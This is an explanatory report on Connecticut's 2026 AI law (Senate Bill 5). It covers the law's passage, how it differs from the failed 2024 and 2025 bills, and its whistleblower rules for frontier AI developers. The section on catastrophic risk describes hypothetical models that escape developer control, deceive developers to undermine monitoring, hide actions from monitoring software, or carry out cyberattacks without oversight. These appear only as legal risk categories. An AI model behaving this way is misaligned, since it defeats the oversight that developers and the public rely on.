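# Connecticut's 2026 artificial intelligence law (Senate Bill 5)

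## What is Senate Bill 5, and what happened to it?

On 21 April 2026 the Connecticut Senate voted 32 to 4 for Senate Bill 5 (SB 5), which regulates several uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and what social media platforms show to minors. The state's House of Representatives passed it by 131 to 17 on 1 May. Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026) attributes the House result to agreement in both parties that AI needs regulating. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed the bill, now Public Act 26-15 ("the Act"), on 27 May. Some of its rules have applied since 1 October 2026, and the last start in 2028.

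The Act is a set of separate rules, each covering one kind of company or one use of AI. A company that runs a companion chatbot has one list of duties, an employer that screens job applicants with software has another, and a shop that uses AI to write its adverts has none. The Act has no single test for deciding which AI systems are risky, and it creates no agency to supervise AI. Its official title, "An Act Concerning Online Safety", describes only some of its rules. The law firm Freshfields, in *Connecticut Poised to Enact One of the Nation's Most Comprehensive AI Laws* (2026), calls it the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, which other writers shorten to the CART Act.

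### From committee to signature

Connecticut's legislature, the General Assembly, has a Senate of 36 members and a House of 151. Senators and representatives sit together on its joint committees, so a bill goes through the committee stage once for both chambers. A committee that backs a bill issues a "joint favorable" report. Legislative staff then check the bill's drafting, estimate its cost and write an explanation of it, and the bill goes to the floor of one chamber and then the other. Both chambers must pass the same text before the governor can sign or veto it.

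SB 5 went to the General Law Committee on 4 February, the first step recorded in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2026). The committee deals with consumer protection, and one of its two chairs, Senator James Maroney, is the bill's main author. It voted on 11 February to draft a full text, had one two weeks later, and held a public hearing on 4 March. The reasons in the committee's report (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) included documented cases of companion chatbots encouraging users towards violence or self-harm. The committee also feared that the most powerful AI models could help people who intend to cause catastrophic damage. On 16 March it approved a rewritten text, known as a substitute, by 21 votes to 0.

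That version reached the Senate's calendar on 2 April as File No. 338. The Judiciary Committee approved it on 10 April. Its report, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), gives no reasons of its own and refers readers to the General Law Committee's. The Appropriations Committee, which handles spending, approved the bill on 17 April. The costs in the fiscal note that the Connecticut General Assembly printed with File No. 338 add up to about $4.3 million for the year to June 2027. Nearly half of that, $2 million, was for a programme to improve health care with AI.

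None of these committees voted on the text that became law. CT Mirror reported that Maroney introduced a strike-all amendment, which replaces a bill's entire text, on the afternoon of 21 April. The Connecticut General Assembly lists it as Senate Amendment A, or LCO 4418. Such an amendment is useful late in a session because the bill keeps its number, its committee approvals and its place on the calendar.

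The Senate changed the bill a good deal. According to the bill analysis by OLR (2026), the legislature's Office of Legislative Research, the Senate removed the health programme, a technology advisory board, a research hub on AI and jobs, and a provision on AI and state employees' collective bargaining agreements. It also removed a "safe harbor" scheme, under which the state would have treated companies that followed approved guidelines as complying with its privacy and consumer protection laws. The additions included a pilot scheme in which private bodies assess AI models, rules on state agencies' own use of AI, and the entire section on social media and minors, which came from House Bill 5037, a separate bill that Lamont had backed.

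Senators had little time to read any of this. Rob Sampson, a Republican, told the chamber that it was the third or fourth strike-all in about 24 hours. The official history lists two other amendments, LCO 4063 and LCO 4261, and the Senate adopted neither. LCO 4261 was a 69-page strike-all recorded under Maroney's name alone. After hours of debate, the Senate adopted Amendment A and passed the amended bill the same evening.

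The House took up the bill on 1 May, five days before the session had to end. It adopted Senate Amendment A unchanged and passed the bill "in concurrence", meaning that both chambers had agreed on an identical text, so the bill did not have to return to the Senate for another vote. CT Mirror reported that opposition was muted, and several Republicans spoke in favour. Pluribus News called the vote a breakthrough for Maroney, whose broader bills had passed the Senate in the two previous years and then failed under threat of a veto. SB 5 received its Public Act number on 11 May and went to the governor on 14 May. Lamont signed it on 27 May.

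### Conflicting page counts and dates

Published descriptions of SB 5 give different lengths, mostly because they draw on different versions of the bill. The enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), has 39 sections on 74 pages. Freshfields gives 71 pages, which is the length of Senate Amendment A, a version with the same provisions in a different layout. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* (2026) gives 64 pages and 37 sections for the bill that the Senate passed, but those figures fit the committee version, whose 37 sections end on page 63. With its fiscal note and analysis attached, the committee version is 106 pages long. CT Mirror's description of a "40-section" bill appears to be rounded.

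AI Law Wiki's *News Connecticut SB 5 AI Regulation 2026* (2026) gives the highest page count for the bill itself, 97, but the origin of that figure is unclear. One of the two sources the wiki cites for it, *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026) by CBIA, the state's main business association, gives "more than 70 pages". The 97-page figure does not match the committee version, LCO 4261, Amendment A or the Act. It may be the length of the General Law Committee's first draft of February. The statement of purpose in the official history mentions an AI Policy Office and an AI "learning laboratory" that are not in the Act, so an early draft could well have been longer. This is a guess, and LCO 4063 is another candidate.

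Confusing earlier versions of Senate Bill 5 with the Public Act, the version that became law, leads to errors about what the law requires. The committee version would have required chatbot operators to remind every user at least once an hour that they were talking to a machine. The Act requires reminders at least every hour for users under 18 and every three hours for adults. AI Law Wiki also lists a right to appeal automated employment decisions and have a person review them, but the Act's employment sections contain no such right.

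Lamont signed the bill on 27 May 2026, according to the bill history and the last page of the Public Act, which reads "Approved May 27, 2026". Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) gives the date as 29 May, and other accounts give 11 May. The 11 May date probably comes from the entry for the Public Act number.

### Three legal terms

Most of the Act's rules for companies are enforced through an older statute, the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, which forbids businesses to act unfairly or deceptively towards the public. These rules class a violation as an unfair trade practice, so the state can pursue it with the powers it already has under the older statute.

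The older statute also lets an injured person sue a business without waiting for the state to act, which lawyers call a private right of action. Most parts of Senate Bill 5 that rely on the statute do not allow these suits and leave enforcement to the Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer.

The Act gives businesses a cure period, or time to correct a violation before the state sues, but only under its rules on employment software. If the Attorney General decides that a business can correct a violation, the office may send a notice, and the business then has 60 days to do so. This option applies only to violations up to 31 December 2027, which covers the first three months after the duties begin on 1 October 2027.

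### The parts and their dates

Every section of the Act has its own effective date, the day on which it becomes part of Connecticut law. The duties in a section can start later if the section names a later day. For example, the sections that require employers to tell applicants about decision software took effect on 1 October 2026, but they apply to an employer who deploys such software "on or after October 1, 2027". AI Law Wiki gives the 2027 date as the effective date of the whole bill, which is a year too late for several other parts.

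The table lists the bill's main parts. A frontier developer (second row) is a company that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant for the largest models. Provenance data are embedded in a file and show where the file came from and how it was altered.

| Part (sections) | Whom it binds | Takes effect | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid AI subscriptions (1) | Companies that sell AI subscriptions to Connecticut residents | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
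| Protection for employees who report dangers (2) | Frontier developers | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026; developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue need an anonymous reporting channel by 1 January 2027 |
| Companion chatbots (4–6) | Operators, meaning those who provide the chatbot to users | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Notices about employment decision tools (7–12) | Makers of the tools, and employers that use them | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2027 |
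| Discrimination through such tools (13–14) | Employers | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| Provenance data in AI-generated images, audio and video (15) | Makers of public generative AI systems with over one million monthly users | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| Disclosure of AI-related layoffs (26) | Employers that file mass-layoff notices under federal law | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
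| AI in state government (37–38) | State agencies | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026; first expanded inventory due by 31 December 2026 |
| Personalised feeds and minors (39) | Platforms that recommend users' posts | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028; first yearly disclosure due by 1 March 2028 |

Two sections on state programmes take effect on 1 July 2027. The first calls only for a plan for a regulatory "sandbox", in which companies could test AI products under lighter rules, with recommendations for legislation due by 1 January 2028. The second covers a pilot scheme for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess AI models against safety standards. The pilot ends on 30 June 2030. Neither programme obliges a company to take part.

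Sixteen of the 39 sections in the enacted text contain the rules for private companies and employers. The other 23 concern the state's own work, including an online AI academy, a working group that must report by 1 February 2027, a study of AI and employment, and changes to the school curriculum. Several of those 23 sections took effect as soon as Lamont signed the bill.

The law's terms for artificial intelligence vary from part to part. The rules on subscriptions, companion chatbots and layoffs share a broad definition of artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The state's inventory of its own systems keeps an older definition, which includes systems designed to "think or act like a human". The provenance rules apply to a "generative artificial intelligence system", which they limit to technology that produces images, audio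 or video, so they do not cover a chatbot that writes only text. A company therefore has to check each part separately to learn which duties apply to it. A company that trains a very large model, sells access by subscription and has a million people a month using it to make images has duties under at least three parts.

Provisions on the same subject can also take effect on different dates. A Connecticut employer that rejects an applicant in December 2026 based on a software score does not yet have to tell the applicant about the software. But if the applicant complains of discrimination, the employer already cannot use its reliance on the software as a defence.

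## Why did it pass in 2026 after earlier bills had failed?

The Senate passed Senator James Maroney's two earlier AI bills, both numbered SB 2, in 2024 and 2025, but the House never voted on either. The 2025 bill passed the Senate 32 to 4, the same count as SB 5 a year later, so Senate support cannot explain why SB 5 became law. Governor Lamont's position changed, as did that of House leaders, who would not bring up a bill he opposed.

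### What the earlier bills would have done

Both versions of SB 2 were about "high-risk" AI systems. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025), the 2025 text defined these as systems intended to make, or be a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about Connecticut residents, including decisions on hiring and dismissal, college admissions, loans, housing, insurance, and access to essential health care or government services. Companies that made or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage a legally protected group. The 2024 definition was looser, and one version of that year's bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered any system that materially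 increased the risk of "unjustified" differences in treatment.

Suppose a property company bought software to score would-be tenants. Under the 2025 bill as first drafted, the developer would have had to give the company documents on the kinds of data behind the system, its known limitations, and how the developer had tested it for discrimination. Before using the scores, the company (the "deployer") would generally have had to adopt a risk management policy and complete an impact assessment. It would then have had to check the system for discrimination at least once a year. If the developer learned that the software had probably discriminated against 1,000 or more people, it would have had 90 days to tell the Attorney General and its known customers. In court, a judge would have presumed that a company that did all this had taken reasonable care, unless the Attorney General showed otherwise.

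The Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage* describes much the same duty of care in the 2024 bill, with exceptions for some small businesses that used high-risk systems. The bill also had a watermarking rule for AI-generated content. Colorado enacted a similar law in 2024, but Connecticut did not.

### Why the House never voted

The Senate passed the first SB 2 on 24 April 2024, 24 to 12, with every Democrat in favour and every Republican against. According to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024), the vote came two days after Maroney offered a compromise that failed to satisfy the governor. Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, Google had moved from opposition to neutrality, and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group with more than 1,000 member companies, opposed it. Republican senators mostly called it premature. John Kissel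 objected that the state would be questioning every business with 50 or more employees about its software.

The bill then needed House Speaker Matt Ritter, a Democrat, to call it for a vote. Ritter had already warned Maroney that this was unlikely unless Maroney addressed the Lamont administration's concerns about the first seven sections. Lamont disliked openly threatening vetoes, and Ritter could spare him from doing so by not calling the bill. After the Senate vote, though, Ritter indicated that he might call it unless the administration said outright that Lamont would veto it.

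Governor Lamont objected to the 2024 bill for several reasons, reported in *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* (Lazzaro, 2024). He did not want each of the 50 states to write its own rules, or Connecticut to go first, and he feared AI start-ups would choose Georgia or Texas instead. He also thought the bill was moving too fast after two weeks of heavy rewriting. He did not rule out state action, and said governors should act together if the federal government would not lead. The session ended on 8 May without a House vote.

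Maroney's second attempt did more to meet the objections. He reached a deal with Senate Republicans at about 9.30 pm on 14 May 2025, and the Senate passed the bill shortly before midnight. All 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans voted for it. The other four Republicans, Eric Berthel, Ryan Fazio, Tony Hwang and Rob Sampson, voted against it (CT Mirror, 2025).

Winning that majority meant removing most of the original bill. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of the amended text, the Senate removed provisions including those on reasonable care, on developers and deployers, and on general-purpose AI. It also removed the impact assessments. Two main duties remained. A business would have had to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious. A business that used AI in a consequential decision would have had to say so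 beforehand and, if the decision went against the person, explain why and let the person correct wrong data and appeal.

Senator Gary Winfield, a Democrat who had worked with Maroney on the issue, voted for the bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it" where the rules on discrimination had been. Maroney apologised to him on the Senate floor, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut State Senate Passes State AI Regulations Bill*.

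The cuts did not win over business either. CBIA pointed out in *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) that the amendment had also removed almost all of the exemptions, so the duty to disclose AI would apply to every kind of business outside health care. The reduced bill's disclosure duty therefore covered more companies than the original's.

Before the vote, Lamont had said he worried about a "patchwork quilt of regulations", with Connecticut's probably stricter and broader than most. He also thought the state's consumer protection laws were already strong. The morning after the vote he was more open, but promised only to read the new text. Ritter told News 12 Connecticut (*CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*) that he would love to bring the bill to a vote if Maroney could reach a deal with the administration. But he shared the governor's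 view that Connecticut was too small to go first, and said it would be easier once other states or Congress had acted. The session ended on 4 June, again without a House vote. CT Mirror attributed this to a veto threat, as in 2024.

Three weeks later, the prospects looked even worse. Krechevsky (2025) reported in *At HBJ event, Lamont, Dem, GOP leaders express skepticism on AI regulation* that Ritter had asked Maroney during the session whether Connecticut would regulate the moon next. Ritter and Stephen Harding, the Senate's Republican leader, both doubted that a comprehensive AI bill could win enough support in the future, but the House passed one ten months later.

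### A new design, and a governor with his own bills

Maroney's 2026 bill replaced the general category of high-risk systems with separate rules for companion chatbots, hiring software and other particular uses. He told CT Mirror in December 2025 that he wanted to look at "more the use than the technology". Paul Cicarella, the senior Republican senator on the General Law Committee, said he was "definitely more supportive" than in earlier years. Chris Davis of CBIA, which had fought both versions of SB 2, also welcomed the more targeted approach, though his organisation still had concerns. The technology industry's lobbyists were more critical. Brianna January, formerly of the trade group Chamber of Progress, called SB 5 "kind of a Frankenstein approach" because it covered so many subjects, and another group, NetChoice, wanted the legislature to pass only the parts on education and the workforce.

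Attorney General William Tong joined Maroney at a press conference on 5 February, in the first days of the session, to back the ideas in SB 5 and in SB 4, a companion bill on data privacy. On 28 January, he and Governor Lamont had also announced a bill to restrict what social media companies could show to minors without a parent's consent. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont and Attorney General Tong Announce Legislation* (2026) describes that bill as modelled on measures in New York, California and Utah. Tong, who would enforce most of these rules, therefore had a part in both Maroney's and Lamont's proposals before they were merged. Critics of SB 5 still argued that existing state laws could already deal with much of the harm, citing a memo on AI that Tong's own office issued that February.

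The social media proposal became House Bill 5037. Lamont's other bill, Senate Bill 86, combined a plan for a regulatory "sandbox", safety protocols for companion chatbots, and a review of state data that might be useful for AI. Hartford Business Journal's *Lamont proposes bill to protect kids from AI ‘chatbots’* (2026) reported that he still favoured a regional approach, but now argued that states should be free to act while there were no federal standards. This was a real change from 2025, when he thought existing law was good enough.

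Both of Lamont's bills went to Maroney's General Law Committee, which heard SB 86 and SB 5 on the same day and later approved both on the same day. By then the two bills overlapped heavily. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), in its 2 April edition, describes SB 86 as having a sandbox provision identical to SB 5's and a similar provision on chatbots. Both the original and the reduced SB 2 of 2025 had also included a sandbox, so the idea was not new with Lamont.

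The April amendment added Lamont's HB 5037 to SB 5, with identical wording on minors and social media. Much of his other bill, SB 86, was already in SB 5, although news reports say the amendment added both.

Maroney explained the merger on the morning of the Senate vote, telling CT Mirror that several AI bills were waiting and little time was left, "so we're trying to combine where we can". CT Mirror wrote that the changes seemed aimed at winning Lamont's support. Both explanations can be true. Lack of time explains why the bills were combined, but the choice of which bills to include still mattered to the governor.

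### What the amendment changed

The strike-all amendment changed the list of subjects in the committee-approved text, File No. 338. It also lightened several duties that appear in both versions and made a few stricter. The table compares the main duties.

| Subject | Committee text (File No. 338) | Strike-all amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Minors and social media | Nothing | The whole of HB 5037's scheme |
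| Harm to minors from companion chatbots | An express right for the minor or a parent to sue, and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation | No separate right to sue or scale of penalties; violations come under the Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| Chatbots that offer minors mental health care | Allowed only with peer-reviewed clinical trial data and a licensed professional's supervision | Allowed with clinical best practices and clear accountability, among other conditions |
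| Employment decisions that go against a person | A statement of reasons and a chance to correct certain data | Neither |
| Discrimination through employment software | A ban on using software in a way that causes discrimination | Use of the software is no defence to a complaint under existing law |
| AI-generated images, audio and video | Developers mark them so that consumers can detect them | Providers with over one million monthly users embed provenance data, where reasonable |
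| Reports of catastrophic risk inside large AI developers | The company must investigate, remove any danger it confirms and send monthly updates | The company must keep an anonymous channel and give "reasonable" updates |
| Voluntary assessment schemes | A safe harbor that counts participants as complying with two state laws | A pilot whose certificates give no protection against state enforcement |

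Employers gained most from the rewriting. They no longer had to explain a rejection, and the rules now covered only software that "meaningfully alters" the outcome. The committee text had covered software that was more than a trivial factor. AI developers also gained, because the amendment left out a provision in File No. 338 that counted a model's escape from its developer's control as one route to catastrophic risk.

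But the amendment also made parts of the bill stricter. AI companies that sell subscriptions now had to get the customer's written acceptance of the terms, not just send a notice. The list of manipulative techniques that chatbots must not use on minors grew longer and more specific, with bans on excessive praise and on feigned distress when a user wants to leave. The employers' cure period, which had no end date in File No. 338, now had one. The new section on social media was probably the most demanding in the bill.

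Some evidence suggests that rewriting the bill won votes. The committee text had unanimous support at first but later met resistance, passing 33 to 7 in the Judiciary Committee and 41 to 12 in Appropriations, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. About 23% of those voting in Appropriations opposed it, compared with 11% in each chamber who opposed the amended bill. This evidence is weak because committee members are not a random sample of the legislature and Appropriations was also considering the cost.

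### The debates

Cicarella opened the Senate debate on 21 April by asking Maroney to explain the bill, and the two men spent most of the first hour going through it section by section. The final text was only hours old, so this was the only explanation many senators would get before voting. Cicarella ended up supporting the bill, saying it would "do more good than any negative".

Others were unhappy with its size and timing. Shortly before the debate, Henri Martin, a Republican, had said that the legislature should consider doing less and "really keep it simple". Sampson's procedural complaint about the string of late rewrites was fair. Committee hearings had covered most of the subjects, including social media under HB 5037, but not the changes in the table above.

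Senator Hwang made the fullest case against the bill itself. According to the Connecticut Senate Republicans' *Sen. Hwang Warns AI Bill Could Undermine CT’s Innovation Economy* (2026), he praised the AI academy and the protections for children, but objected to combining them in a single bill with rules that would be costly for business, especially small and new technology firms. He warned that companies would build or expand just across the border, and said that neighbouring New York and Massachusetts had a more targeted approach.

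Hwang was right about the bundling, since a senator who wanted the academy but not the hiring rules had to cast a single vote on both. His point about small firms is harder to accept as he put it, because several of the heaviest duties apply only to very large companies, such as AI developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. It has more force for the hiring and chatbot rules, which have no such threshold and so also cover small companies that make recruitment software or companion apps.

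Hwang and Sampson, who had both voted against SB 2 the year before, were again among SB 5's main critics. Harding thought that a state of four million people should leave such a fast-moving technology to the federal government. Saud Anwar, a Democrat and a physician, answered the calls for delay by describing a teenage boy who died by suicide after a chatbot had encouraged him. The Senate then passed the bill.

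The House debate on 1 May lasted about three hours and began in the same way as the Senate's, with Representative Gary Turco, a Democrat, answering questions from David Rutigliano, a Republican on the General Law Committee. CT Mirror reported that senators had argued mainly about the effect on business, whereas much of the House debate was about the urgency of acting. Rutigliano said that the bill was not "overbearing" and would not stifle innovation. Christie Carpino, also a Republican, said that a vote against it would neither protect residents nor help businesses. Joe Hoxha, another Republican, said he did not want to wait for the federal government, regulators or the free market, because the matter was too important for young people.

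Tina Courpas and Bill Buckbee, both Republicans, were more doubtful. Courpas worried about overreach and wanted Connecticut to be able to compete with other states for AI companies. Buckbee doubted that a state could do much to regulate the internet, and said that the rules for children felt "more like theater". Most of the criticism in the Senate was about cost, but Buckbee's was mainly about whether the rules would work. They may do little if platforms and chatbot companies can't reliably tell who is a minor.

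### Which explanation fits best?

Federal inaction, which supporters often gave as their reason, is a weak explanation for why the bill passed in 2026. "We can no longer wait for DC to act", Maroney said after the Senate vote, in the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (2026). But Senate Democrats had made the same argument in 2025, when it was just as true, and the House did not vote. Opponents could also use the argument against the bill, as Harding did, and by 2026 the federal government was openly pressing states not to regulate AI. Federal inaction may still have gradually influenced Lamont. He had said in 2024 that states might have to act if the federal government did not, and two years later it still had not.

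The actions of other states probably mattered more. Lamont and Ritter had both objected to Connecticut going first. By the spring of 2026, California and New York had laws on the most powerful AI models, and Lamont could point to three states with social media measures like his own. Ritter had predicted in 2025 that action by other states would make a bill easier to pass. It removed an objection that Maroney could not have met by redrafting the bill.

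Concern about children clearly helped. A Los Angeles jury had found in March 2026 that the design of Meta's and Google's platforms put young people's mental health at risk. Lamont said in February that his focus was to "protect the kids", and WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026) reported that he spoke at the signing ceremony on 2 June of giving parents "the rights to protect your kid". The reduced SB 2 of 2025 had contained much less on this subject. Yet some parents and digital rights groups opposed the social media rules, which were among the most disputed parts of the package, so the bill did not pass simply because those rules were popular. Concern about children also does not explain why a governor who had resisted rules on automated decisions now accepted some for employers.

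A better explanation is that SB 5 was weaker, in the sense that it placed a lighter burden on ordinary Connecticut businesses. CT Mirror judged that late additions had brought the bill close to the 2025 bill in scale and breadth. But the reduced SB 2 would still have applied to almost any business with a customer-facing AI system, and to decisions about loans, housing and education as well as jobs. SB 5 dropped the general duty to disclose and, of those decisions, covered only employment. Most of its new burdens fell on chatbot companies, social media platforms and large AI developers, few of which are based in Connecticut. Lamont had said he feared driving AI businesses out of the state, and this design gave him less reason to worry. Several House Republicans also said the bill had addressed many of their concerns about small businesses.

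Governor Lamont's stake in the bill best explains why it passed in 2026. His proposal, HB 5037, had cleared its committee on 11 March and could have gone to the floor alone. Once an amendment added it to SB 5, a veto would have blocked his own proposal along with Senator Maroney's. CT Mirror reported a deal between the two men and took the amendment as a sign that Lamont would now let their legislation pass or fail together. His spokesperson praised the bill on the day of the Senate vote, and the House, which had waited for his approval in both earlier years, took it up ten days later. It is less clear whether Lamont would have signed the same rules for business without his own proposals attached. The 2025 bill's failure does not settle the question, because that bill lacked his social media proposal and also placed heavier burdens on local firms.

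## What does it require of the developers of the most powerful AI models?

Section 2, the only part of the Act aimed specifically at developers of the most powerful AI models, is about their employees. It restricts how a developer may treat staff who report dangers, and it requires the largest developers to give their safety staff an anonymous way to reach the company's leadership. The Act does not regulate how companies build these models. It does not require a developer to test a model for catastrophic dangers before release, publish a safety plan or tell the state when something goes wrong. The pilot scheme for outside assessment of models is voluntary.

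Mondaq's summary lists duties to investigate employees' reports and to eliminate dangers immediately, but these were in the committee version and are not in the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* more accurately says that Connecticut borrowed terms from California's and New York's laws on powerful models, but not their requirements for published frameworks, transparency reports or incident reports.

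### Which developers the Act covers

A frontier developer is any person or company doing business in Connecticut that trains, starts training or intends to train a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a machine-based system that learns from a broad set of data, produces general outputs and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A large language model fits this definition, but a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins probably does not, even if its training exceeded the computing threshold.

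The usual estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that it learns from. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out the adjustments. For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the sum is:

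6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

That is just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would need about 9.6 × 10^25 operations and fall just short. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The estimate counts only the parameters used, so a model's advertised size can be misleading.

Operations used in later training also count toward the threshold. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward, exceeds the threshold.

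According to the General Law Committee's report, Vahid Behzadan of the Connecticut AI Alliance asked the committee to make sure that the definition did not accidentally cover academic researchers or small start-ups. The alliance is a consortium that includes 21 colleges and universities. For models trained from scratch, the risk is small. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, which few universities could afford.

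The law is less clear about a university that lightly modifies someone else's very large model. The definition adds computing power "used for original training" to the power used for later changes, but does not specify whose original training counts. The better reading is that only the university's own computing counts, because the definition covers a person who "uses, or intends to use" that amount. New York avoids much of this problem by exempting academic research at accredited colleges in the state, but Connecticut has no such exemption.

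Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the last calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. A small laboratory owned by a rich technology company therefore qualifies, but a start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors and has hardly any sales does not, even if its model is just as powerful.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

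The Act protects reports about dangers from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or losses. Exactly 50 people would not be enough, although Freshfields gives the figure as "50+". A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property loss.

The incident must also take one of two forms. In one, the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the other, the model acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A cyberattack here means both getting into a system without permission and impairing the system or its data. A model that only copied secret files would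 not meet that definition, although the copying might count as theft.

The Act excludes lawful activity of the federal government, risks from combining a model with other software if the model did not materially increase the risk, and information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from any source other than "the foundation model".

This last exclusion differs by one word from the one in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the 2025 law that Connecticut's text closely follows. In California the information must be available from a source other than "a foundation model", according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If a rival's public chatbot already explains how to make a certain toxin, a developer in Connecticut could argue that its own model's explanation is excluded. That argument would fail in California, because the rival's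 chatbot also runs on a foundation model. The difference in wording may well be a drafting accident.

The Senate's late rewrite also left a key term undefined. The committee version, which the Connecticut General Assembly printed in the spring, defined catastrophic risk as a risk from a "foundation model". The Act changes this to "frontier model", which section 2 never defines. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* notes that California defines a frontier model separately, whereas Connecticut puts the computing threshold in its definition of the developer. An employee who is worried about one of a frontier developer's smaller models may therefore be unprotected, because the company can argue that it is not a frontier model. California's whistleblower rules cover any foundation model that such a company makes.

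California and New York also count a model's escape from human control as a route to catastrophic risk, but the Connecticut Senate dropped that provision. The cyberattack rule partly makes up for this, since it could still cover an escaped model that broke into and damaged computer systems. But an employee who finds that a model can escape the company's control now has to connect that finding to a weapon, a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes.

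### Who can report, and what the company must do

Most of section 2 protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address at least one of four kinds of risk:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its parameters), alters them or copies them out, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
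- A model deceives its developer in a way that undermines the developer's control or monitoring and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deception clause applies only to behaviour outside tests designed to provoke it. It could cover a model that hid its actions from the company's monitoring software during ordinary work, if the behaviour also showed the higher risk the clause requires. Developers run such tests deliberately, so a bad result in one is not in itself an incident. The clause only identifies whose job is covered, so an employee who studies deception still has to connect a report to a catastrophic risk to get the protection.

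This group excludes many people who might notice a danger, including sales staff and engineers with no responsibility for these risks. It probably excludes contractors too, which matters because developers can hire outside experts to look for dangerous abilities. The Act takes its definition of "employee" from an older state law, and a case note in Justia's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023) records that an appeal court treated an independent contractor as outside that definition. California's legislature also dropped contractors from its protections before passing SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

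Since 1 October 2026, no frontier developer may make, adopt or enforce a rule, policy or contract that allows certain kinds of punishment of employees for making protected reports. Any employee may report a suspected breach of the law to a public body, and a covered employee may report an issue that gives reasonable cause to believe that the company is endangering the public through a catastrophic risk.

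Every frontier developer must also tell its covered employees about their rights. It can keep a notice on display in its workplaces, give new staff an equivalent notice and send one periodically to remote staff. Or it can send every covered employee a written notice each year and make sure they acknowledge it. The posting option covers "any workplace" that the developer maintains, which on its face includes an office in San Francisco, though Connecticut might have trouble enforcing that. The committee version's posting option covered only workplaces "in the state".

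By 1 January 2027, each large frontier developer must also have a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports.

### One report, from the employee to the board

Suppose a large frontier developer plans to release a new model in February 2027. A biologist on its testing team finds that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, including steps she cannot find in any public source. Her manager tells her the release will go ahead.

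She is a covered employee because her job is to assess this kind of risk. If a colleague in the billing department saw the same results, the company would not have to let him use the channel.

To use the anonymous reporting channel, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that her information points to a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The ban on retaliatory policies has a stricter test, "reasonable cause to believe", so an employee who is sincere but badly mistaken can use the channel without qualifying for that protection.

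The company must then give her "reasonable updates" on the status of its investigation and what it has done. It therefore needs a way to reach her without knowing her name, such as a numbered case that she can check online. The committee version expressly required the updates to preserve her anonymity, but the Act does not. Even so, a company could hardly call its channel anonymous if the updates exposed the people who used it.

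However, the Act does not require the company to investigate. It mentions an investigation only as a subject for the updates. If the managers decide to do nothing, they can tell her that.

At least once a quarter, the company must share her report and its updates with its officers and directors. If she has accused the head of research, who is an officer, of hiding her results, the company must keep both from him but still send them to the others. This duty is probably the most useful one in section 2, because directors who have received a written warning cannot easily claim later that they did not know. But if the company shares reports at the end of each quarter, the board may not see a report from early February until the end of March, after the model's release. Section 2 does not then require the directors to withdraw the model or inform the state.

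### If the company punishes her

The Act prohibits any rule, policy or contract that allows a company to retaliate against an employee. Few companies would put this in writing. If a manager dismisses an employee in retaliation, the state may have to show that the manager was enforcing a policy, perhaps an unwritten one.

Most published summaries don't address this problem. BCLP's *Connecticut's Online Safety Act* (2026) describes the section as a ban on retaliation itself. The official analysis by OLR is inconsistent, with a heading about disciplining whistleblowers and a text about rules that allow it. A court could adopt the broader reading, since the General Law Committee wanted employees to be able to report "without fear of retaliation". But the committee's report has a disclaimer that it does not represent the legislature's intent, so a court may not give it much weight.

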